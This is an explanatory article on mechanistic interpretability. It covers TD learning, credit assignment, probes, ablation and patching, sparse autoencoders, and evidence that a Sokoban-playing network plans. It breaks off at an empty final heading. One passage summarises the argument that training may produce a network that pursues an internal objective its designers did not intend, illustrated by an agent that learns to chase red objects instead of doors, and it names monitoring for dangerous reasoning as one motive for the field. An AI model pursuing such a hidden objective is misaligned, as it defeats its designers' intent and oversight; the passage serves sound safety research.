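# Locating credit assignment and planning inside trained neural networks

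## What would it mean to find credit assignment or planning inside a network?

An artificial neural network computes its outputs using many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers design that procedure, but they don't write the steps by which the trained network plays chess or answers a question, and in most cases nobody knows what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network compute what. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what networks can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as the networks grow.

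Credit assignment and planning are two of the functions that researchers in this field look for, and any system that acts over time could use them. Credit assignment is working out which earlier actions, or which parts of a network, were responsible for an outcome. Planning is choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible sequences of future actions. Both may draw on abstract knowledge, such as a goal or a map of the surroundings. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

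### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. At each step, the agent observes the current situation, or state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A chess program might receive a reward of 1 for the winning move and 0 for every earlier move. The agent's policy maps each state to probabilities of actions. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

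Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives several interpretations of γ: the agent may care less about the distant future, the episode may have a fixed chance of ending at every step, or discounting may simply make learning less noisy.

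The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both values depend on the policy as well as the state. In one of Jensen's simulations, an agent walks along a cliff towards a goal. The squares beside the cliff have high value under the best policy but low value under a random one, even close to the goal, because the random agent often falls off.

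### The temporal-difference error, worked by hand

An agent has to learn its values from experience. It can wait until an episode ends and correct every estimate using the total reward, or it can use temporal-difference (TD) learning to correct each estimate one step later. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, compare TD learning to a driver who expected to be home in 30 minutes but after 25 is still in a traffic jam with another 25 to go. The driver can revise the estimate without waiting to get home.

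The method rests on a consistency requirement. If the values are right, the value of a state should equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The TD error measures by how much a single step violates this:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, r the reward it received on leaving, and s′ the state it has reached. A positive δ means that things went better than expected. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, with a step size α between 0 and 1:

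V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C in order, and then the episode ends. It receives nothing on leaving A or B and a reward of 1 on leaving C. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. All values start at 0, and the value after the episode ends is always 0.

In the first episode, the steps from A and B produce no error because the value estimates and rewards are all zero. The step from C gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises V(C) to 0.5. In the second episode, C has a positive value, so the step from B gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and V(B) rises to 0.225. The step from A first produces an error in the third episode, when δ = 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025.

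| Episode | δ leaving A | δ leaving B | δ leaving C | V(A) after | V(B) after | V(C) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

Credit for the reward has moved backwards one state per episode, although the agent never looked back over its path. With more episodes, the values approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the errors shrink to zero.

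Neuroscience offers a precedent for finding such a quantity inside a working system. Jensen recounts that in 1997 Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in animals learning to expect juice. The neurons' activity resembled a TD error, including in how it shifted from the reward to earlier events that predicted it. Neuroscientists have since disputed the simple version of this account, but it gave them a definite pattern to test for.

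### Three things called credit assignment

The phrase has several meanings, and a claim to have found credit assignment in a network is empty until one of them is fixed.

*Structural credit assignment* concerns weights. During training, a program called the optimiser calculates how a small change to each weight would affect a measure of error, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes this as giving credit or blame to individual parameters, but does not cover it further.

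*Temporal credit assignment* concerns actions. A learning rule works out which earlier action earned a later reward, as TD learning did along the chain. In a network both happen together: the TD error indicates that the estimate for some state was too low, and the optimiser spreads the correction over the weights that produced the estimate. (Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights directly, making actions that turned out well more probable.)

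Value and credit are related but can differ. Pignatelli and colleagues give a small example in which the agent's first action alone determines whether it reaches the reward. Every later state on the branch that leads to the reward has a high value, but no action taken there affects the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines an action's credit as the average difference in reward between taking that action and taking an alternative from the same state, with both runs continued in the same way. The later actions in the example get no credit by this definition.

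Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer. Language models now learn from rewards too, and Zhang cites a set-up in which agents repairing software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. If training uses only the final success or failure and applies it equally to every token, a bad command on the third turn gets the same blame as dozens of sound steps after it.

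*Credit assignment in activations* takes place while the weights stay fixed. Jensen reproduces an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2018), who trained a network with internal memory on many versions of a game with two slot machines. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, with its weights fixed, it could try both machines in a new game and settle on the better one. Slow learning in the weights had produced a faster learning process in its activations.

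These distinctions affect what a search inside a network can find. The optimiser and the TD rule are ordinary code outside the network, and they stop running when training ends. They may leave accurate values in the network, so it can hold the results of credit assignment without doing any itself. A network like the one Wang and colleagues trained must be doing more than holding those results, because its choices still improve with each new reward. This improvement alone doesn't show whether the network computes anything like a TD error.

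### Planning and rules of thumb

Values let an agent act well without looking ahead. If the agent on the three-state chain could also stop in any state, ending the episode with no reward, then after enough episodes it would learn action values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. It would then go straight to the reward just by comparing two stored numbers in each state. An agent that imagined the whole route first would make the same moves.

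A model-based agent uses a model of its environment to simulate the effects of different actions before it picks one. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, does this with a search algorithm that explores possible continuations using a learned model. Such search takes a lot of computation. With four moves available at each step, there are over a million different sequences of ten moves, so practical planners either look only a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values, or follow only a few promising sequences.

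A model-free agent learns from reward without anyone giving it a model of its environment or explicitly teaching it one. The name describes how people built and trained the agent. It leaves open whether training has produced something inside that works like a planner, and a definition that demands an explicit model would rule this out in advance. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a looser one, which they applied to a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if:

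- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision. An agent that uses a model only during training, to improve its stored values, does not qualify. Bush and colleagues note that researchers in classical AI and neuroscience define planning in much the same way. The definition is loose because it allows any method of predicting consequences, and this makes the second condition the hardest to check. Evidence that a network contains its next ten moves helps establish the first condition but gives little indication of whether the network compared those moves with any alternatives.

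The rival explanation is that the network has learned rules of thumb, which match patterns in the current state to particular moves without comparing futures. Quick adaptation to a changed environment doesn't prove that a network is planning instead. Jensen tested several agents in simulation, moving the goal after 40 episodes. A model-based agent that received the new rewards adapted quickly, while a TD learner, which had no mechanism for receiving them, did not. But another agent also adapted quickly without simulating anything. It used a successor representation, a stored table of the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each state from every other. Multiplying the table by the new rewards gives new values immediately.

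The successor representation describes the futures an agent's old policy would produce, so it can fail when the goal changes. Jensen's agent, for example, missed a large reward placed in a corner that its old policy seldom visited. The successor representation still complicates the search for planning, because an agent that uses it has detailed information about its own future and copes with many changes of goal without comparing plans.

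### What there is to find inside a network

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation, such as turning negative results into zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. Because training fixes the weights, while the activations are computed anew for each input, a plan for the current position would have to be in the activations.

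Inspecting a network's activations one unit, or neuron, at a time often works poorly, because single neurons tend to respond to several different kinds of thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). A common explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more things than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026). Researchers therefore look for features, which are units or directions in the activations that stand for something identifiable. A direction is a particular weighted combination of many units.

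Some features represent things close to the input, such as a wall on a certain square, while abstract features apply to many inputs that look quite different. Bush and colleagues give the example of the number of empty targets in Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. Thousands of boards have two empty targets but may have little else in common. A network that represents this number has discarded the layout and kept a fact about how much work is left.

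In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the activations have a convenient meeting place. The model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text, called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next, in simplified form, as

r_next(t) = r(t) + attention(t) + MLP(t)

where r(t) is the vector at position t. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small network within the layer, processes each position separately. Both read the stream and add their results to it, so a late layer can pick up what an early one wrote.

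A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A component is a place in the network, such as a neuron or an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), while a feature is a hypothesis about what the activity there means. Circuits need not follow the method a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained to do clock arithmetic, which a person might solve by carrying. The network instead turned numbers into waves and combined them, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. A learned planner might differ just as much from a textbook search algorithm.

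Claims to have found a function therefore vary in strength. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers first asked whether a network encodes some property, then whether a component causes a behaviour, and then which algorithm leads from input to output. Suppose a neuron's activation rises and falls with the TD error. This correlation shows only that the information is present. If changing the activation shifts the agent's later choices in the expected direction, the network uses that information. To show that the neuron computes the TD error, researchers would also have to trace its inputs and find that the reward and the next state's value add to its activation, while the previous state's value subtracts from it.

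### Why look inside at all

Part of the motive is practical. Sharkey and colleagues hope that knowledge of mechanisms will let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, predict their behaviour in new situations and edit them precisely. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had a more specific worry. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they argued that training might produce a network that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training would have favoured this objective because it led to good results on the training tasks. Nobody would have written it, and it could differ from what the designers wanted.

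Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there, so if the agent is moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may skilfully pursue the wrong thing. The example shows only what could happen, and they concede that they do not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a network to pursue a coherent goal. They are more confident that finding out whether a network runs a search requires examining its algorithm. Good results are not enough evidence, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. In the red-door mazes, the algorithm is also the only place where the two objectives differ.

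## Which tools can isolate a component, and what does each establish?

A linear probe can show that a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Steering, ablation and patching test whether the network uses it, and reading the weights comes closest to showing how the network computes it.

### Reading information out and writing it back

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activations g at one place. Each recording gets a label for the property of interest, such as whether the agent later went left. A simple classifier then learns a weight vector w that makes the score

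score = w · g

high when the property holds and low when it doesn't. (The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.) If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to read.

A probe may decode a property that the network did little to compute, because the probe might work it out from traces of the raw input. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with a second set trained directly on the Sokoban board. They also used small probes, some with only 160 weights, which had little capacity to learn the task themselves. An untrained copy of the network is another useful baseline. Even random weights can mix the input in a way that makes a property easier to decode, so only the improvement over this baseline comes from training. Even with these controls, a probe may detect information that the network never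 uses.

Steering with the probe's own vector tests whether the network uses the information the probe detects. The researcher adds w to the activations while the network runs and watches what the agent does. Suppose that one layer of a tiny maze-playing network has three activations, g = (0.5, −1, 2), and that a probe for "will go left" has the weights w = (1, −1, −1). The probe's score is 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5, which is negative, so it predicts that the agent won't go left. Adding w changes the activations to (1.5, −2, 1) and the score to 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5, so the probe now predicts that the agent will go left. The score was bound to rise, because adding w to any activations raises it by w · w = 3, whatever the rest of the network does.

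The action depends on the next layer. Suppose the agent goes left when u · g is positive, where u is that layer's list of weights. If u = (1, 0, −1), steering moves u · g from −1.5 to 0.5 and the agent goes left. If u = (1, 1, 0), u · g is −0.5 both before and after steering, so the action doesn't change. The probe could be equally accurate in both networks. In the second, the combination of numbers it reads would only be correlated with the combination that determines the action.

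Steering needs a control too, since any large enough change to the activations may change behaviour. Bush and colleagues compared their probe vectors with random vectors of similar length. In one test, the random vectors made the agent take a longer route, as intended, about 30% of the time. Steering can also push activations to values that never occur when the network runs normally. Success then shows that a direction can control the behaviour, but the network may not normally use that direction to do so.

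### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what fails. The researcher can replace its activation with zero, its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resampling). The choice of replacement can determine the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing, so the selected neurons looked like part of how the model recalls capitals.

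But replacing the same 12 activations with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model depended on a constant signal from them, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later layers sometimes compensate for the loss.

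To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the measure

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole network) − m(none))

where m measures how strongly the network shows the behaviour, and m(none) is its value when they ablate every component. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablate the circuit and keep the rest, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. If it doesn't, something outside the circuit can do the job as well. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model with roughly 32,000 connections between its components, and added two checks. A random circuit of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain the components that people had already found by hand.

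Activation patching makes a more specific comparison. Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". A second version has John giving the drink, so the answer becomes "Mary". The researcher runs the model on both versions, then runs it again on one of them with a single activation copied from the other. A common measure of the effect is the logit difference

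LD = logit(John) − logit(Mary)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a word. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two directions. Copying from the Mary version into the John version tests whether the original activation was necessary for "John". Copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to bring "John" back.

Even so, a patch can change the answer by disrupting the model rather than by transferring specific information. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the first-step question made Qwen3-1.7B prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this case) in 10 of 11 such questions, and copying random neurons' activations never did. But a control that used activations from an unrelated two-step question also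 removed most of the margin for the right answer. Part of the effect was therefore disruption, so the shift to "Simba" doesn't by itself show that the neurons carry "Simba".

Patching a direction instead of whole neurons carries a further risk. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction and activating a direction at right angles to it both changed the behaviour as expected. A patch may also activate a normally inactive pathway.

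### Finding better units than neurons

These tools need something to act on, and single neurons often mix several meanings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to split activations into more meaningful units. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which only a few entries differ from zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Training minimises the average of

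‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z and multiplies the sum by λ, which sets how strongly training discourages active features. Each entry has its own direction, and ĥ is essentially a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1 because, as Barez and colleagues explain, an SAE could otherwise shrink every entry and lengthen every direction, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser.

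On its own, an SAE gives only a list of candidate features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but they still have to ablate or steer it to find out what it does. They should also replace the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and check that the network behaves as before.

A common problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that some features almost never activate. Barez and colleagues report that this may affect 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE. Another common problem is that a general feature can miss cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. A researcher who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the first letter.

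A transcoder imitates a computation instead of rebuilding one set of activations. It learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of features, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. With these replacements in place, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single input, in which the nodes are features and the edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the output. They hold the remaining non-linear operations at the values those took on that input, which makes the contributions add up. Arora and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary neurons. They estimate a neuron's contribution as

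contribution ≈ Δv × ∂m/∂v

which is the difference in its activation between two inputs, multiplied by how steeply the measured behaviour m changes with that activation.

An attribution graph describes how the replacement network processes one input. The original network may work differently, and whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Testing the graph therefore requires changing a feature in the original network and checking whether the predicted effect follows.

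### Reading the weights

In the maze example, a researcher who could read u would not have needed the steering experiment. Adding w changes the next layer's result by u · w, which is 2 in the first network and 0 in the second. Researchers can therefore use weights to predict what a component will do on untested inputs. In an attention head, one combination of weight matrices (the query-key circuit) determines which positions the head attends to, and another (the output-value circuit) determines what it copies from them.

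In a real network, many layers and non-linear operations lie between a component and the output. A connection can also have large weights but carry no signal on the inputs the network receives. Researchers therefore have to check their reading of the weights against recorded activations.

### A transformer that finds paths in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, combined most of these tools to study one small network trained to find paths through trees. A tree is a branching diagram in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The input listed the edges of a 16-node tree as parent-child pairs in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root. The goal was always a leaf, a node with no children. The network had to output the path from root to goal one node at a time, without writing intermediate reasoning. It had six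 layers with one attention head each, and after training on 150,000 trees it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

Suppose the path is 2 → 7 → 4 → 9. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent onto the position of its child, so the position for 9 in the edge list now also holds 4. The head also copies the goal, 9, to the last position in the input. In the second layer, the head finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies 9's parent, 4, to the last position. The third layer finds 7 in the same way, and the fourth finds 2. The path is currently at 2, so the next step is 7.

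Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. It climbs one level per layer, so it covers at most five edges. For longer paths, the network runs the same process in parallel from other nodes and stores the partial paths at positions whose original content it no longer uses, such as commas. It then joins the partial paths. As a fallback, it favours children of the current node that are not dead ends.

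The main tests appear below. The F1 score measures a probe's accuracy from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 copies each parent to its child's position | Linear probe for the whole edge | F1 rises from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 after it |
| Layer 1 copies the goal to the current position | Linear probe for the goal | F1 rises from 0.03 to 1.00 |
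| Each later layer climbs one level | Causal scrubbing | Close to 100% of performance recovered on paths of up to five edges |
| Other positions store useful partial paths | Linear probe, then patching after layer 4 | F1 of 0.93; patching does no harm up to four edges, little at five and much more beyond |
| The last two layers find the current node's children | Linear probe, then reading of weights | F1 rises from 0 after layer 4 to 0.98 after layer 6 |

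Causal scrubbing is a stricter form of patching. If the account is right, the head in layer 3 should produce the same output for any two trees in which the same node lies two levels above the goal, however much the trees differ elsewhere. The researchers swapped the head's output between such trees and calculated

recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the average prediction error of the scrubbed network, of random guessing and of the normal network. A wrong account would have predicted harmless swaps that in fact did damage. This happened in the last two layers on longer paths, where the heads do something other than climb.

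The weights showed that these two heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers its child's score and raises its parent's. The scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree therefore only fall, while those of most other nodes rise and fall by about the same amount. The score of a child of the current node doesn't fall, and it rises if that child has children of its own.

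The network was trained on only a small fraction of all possible trees, so it could hardly have memorised the answers. But each node has one parent, so climbing from the goal never requires choosing between routes. Bush and colleagues therefore describe this as a much simpler form of reasoning than planning. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves upwards, and the network had separate symbols for a node as parent and as child, which made its task easier to analyse than natural language.

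A later theoretical result suggests that other networks can learn such algorithms too. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees in either direction if it can write out its intermediate steps.

### Can several explanations fit the same network?

Brinkmann and colleagues' tests all support one algorithm, but a different algorithm might also have passed them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to list the possibilities. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic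 gates in 536 ways on average. They then tried matching two candidate algorithms to the network's neurons, and 159 of the matches passed every intervention test. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number.

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia language models, using word sets that differed in how common the words were. The circuits contained different connections, but each worked on the inputs used to find the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for most of the word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method could also detect circuits that differed in function as well as structure, as it did in small transformers trained to copy after one cue and answer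 from memory after another.

Yavuz found that even within one group of 12 neurons, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer when patched alone. This was true for 17 of the 28 two-step questions where patching the whole group flipped the answer.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour. That may be enough for steering a network, but it doesn't settle whether the network plans or follows learned patterns. A better reply is to rely on what the successful explanations have in common. If every circuit that passes the tests works backward from the goal, it matters little which connections each one uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search, keeping the connections that recur, and testing exactly those connections. Leaving in all the outgoing connections of the chosen components inflated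 accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Extra assumptions can also narrow the possibilities. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can identify a valid high-level description of a system with low-rank structure, in which many units do similar jobs. Its tests cover simulated systems and a network that does arithmetic.

A second objection is that a flexible enough mapping can make a network appear to implement an algorithm it doesn't use. To test for an algorithm with a variable such as "the node above the goal", a researcher looks for a mapping from activations to that variable, swaps the corresponding part of the activations between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved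 that without this restriction, a network that solves a task can match any algorithm for it, under fairly mild assumptions (for example, that no layer loses information about the input). They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which could not do the John-and-Mary task at all, and still got a perfect match with an algorithm for it. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained.

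These results support keeping mappings simple and trying them on untrained networks, just as with probes. However, a linear mapping will miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds the test that a good explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that a contrived mapping will pass this test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats a successful match as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that a yes-or-no verdict works poorly for partial explanations.

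SAE features raise a similar problem, because they may reflect the SAE as much as the network. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can find substantially different features. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. Researchers can avoid this problem by using neurons, which don't depend on a second network. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave a nearly perfect circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects, as sparse as circuits built from SAE features. Circuits built from neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLPs' outputs, which earlier comparisons had used. But Yavuz's alternative subsets also consisted of neurons, so fixing the set of units doesn't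 make the circuit unique.

Lin and Liu argue that passing a test is not enough to identify a mechanism, because the conclusion also depends on assumptions that papers rarely state. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section on these assumptions. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions and test at least one. In a steering experiment, for example, a researcher might assume that the added vector keeps activations within their normal range, and can check this by comparing the steered activations with those from ordinary runs.

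## Does a network trained only by reward to play Sokoban plan?

In the version of Sokoban that researchers use, a level is an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four target squares. The player must get every box onto a target. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping onto its square, but cannot pull a box, push two at once or push one into a wall. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved.

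Other mistakes become apparent only later. Suppose one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target immediately earns a reward of 1, but it blocks the corridor, so the player can no longer finish the level and earn the reward of 10. To avoid this, the player must consider the far box before pushing the first one. Each step also incurs a small penalty, and the player has about 120 steps to finish.

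### The DRC network

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The layers are convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every square, and recurrent, so their memory carries over from one update to the next.

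Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three of its layers. It can therefore make nine updates in sequence before it moves, and because its memory persists, it can continue unfinished computation on the next move. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board. After the third tick, a small final network turns the last layer's output into a probability for each move and an estimate of the state's value.

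Guez and colleagues trained this network by model-free reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, without building in the rules of Sokoban or a search algorithm. It solved 99% of new levels of the same kind, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

### Thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour. In one test, they forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept running, to see whether it could use the extra time. This improved performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which were chosen because a smaller trained network had failed them ten times. A simpler recurrent network without the board layout gained nothing.

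Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that it sometimes gains extra time by walking in a loop. It returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty. They counted 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

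Several experiments suggest that this "pacing" serves a purpose. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original route for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The retrained network stood still more and looped less, while the total time it spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

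The extra thinking time seems to prevent greedy mistakes. In levels that the agent could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

These results don't settle whether the network plans. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post by researchers at FAR AI, where Taufeeque works, also describes the pacing results. A reader of the post asked whether the extra time might simply work like extra layers, letting the network recognise more complicated patterns on the board. Such a network could also avoid greedy pushes and do better with more time, without considering any sequence of future moves.

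### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They trained a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of new levels and guessed that its board-shaped memory might hold two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

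If the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square up, the first two squares on the route are labeled "right", the third is labeled "up", and squares that no box will leave are labeled "never". The labels describe future pushes, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each square's label. Each "1x1" probe received only the 32 activations at that square from one layer. The baseline probe received the contents of the same square on the raw board. Because "never" is the correct label for most squares, a probe could be highly accurate without ever predicting a direction. They therefore scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels.

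| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square gives little indication of where a route will go. But the network's activations at one square also predict the route much better than the raw contents of nine squares do, so the network must have brought in information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns.

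Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its upcoming actions in order. Probes that received a layer's entire memory predicted these actions only slightly better than probes that received the raw board. The network seems instead to store its plan as directions attached to squares of the board.

### How the arrows appear

To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 score for both kinds of arrow rose over these ticks in all three layers. The network's first plan was often wrong, but over the extra ticks the plan came to match the agent's later actions more closely.

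*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's own summary of the work, argues that there would be no particular reason to expect the score to rise if the agent were just looking up remembered moves. The result does count against a simple lookup, but the score measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour, so it would also rise if a pattern-matching network settled on its moves gradually.

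Plans also improve faster during pacing, and the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe for box directions. Its F1 score was 51% at the start of pacing loops, compared with 68% at matching times outside them. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 elsewhere.

The arrows appear in an order that resembles a search. In some levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand, a line of arrows grows forward from a box until it reaches a target. In others, the line grows backward from a target to a box, or lines grow from both ends and meet in between. Several routes can grow during the same tick because the network updates every square at once, whereas standard search algorithms extend one position at a time. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel search in both directions.

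They tested this account on levels like the corridor example above. If the network has to extend a route back from the far end before it can detect the danger at the entrance, longer corridors should require more time. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. The decoded plans showed the route growing back towards the entrance, and the planned first push changing once the route reached it. The delay alone would be weaker evidence, because any process that passes information from square to square takes longer over a greater distance.

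Some decoded plans also change as though the network had detected a flaw in them. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the following ticks, arrows along a longer route replaced them. In another level, the arrows initially led two boxes to the same target. One box could not reach any other target, and the network redirected the other.

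Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found a way around it in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples out of five. In this small sample, the network was better at getting around new walls than at switching to shorter routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished.

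### Making the agent follow a different plan

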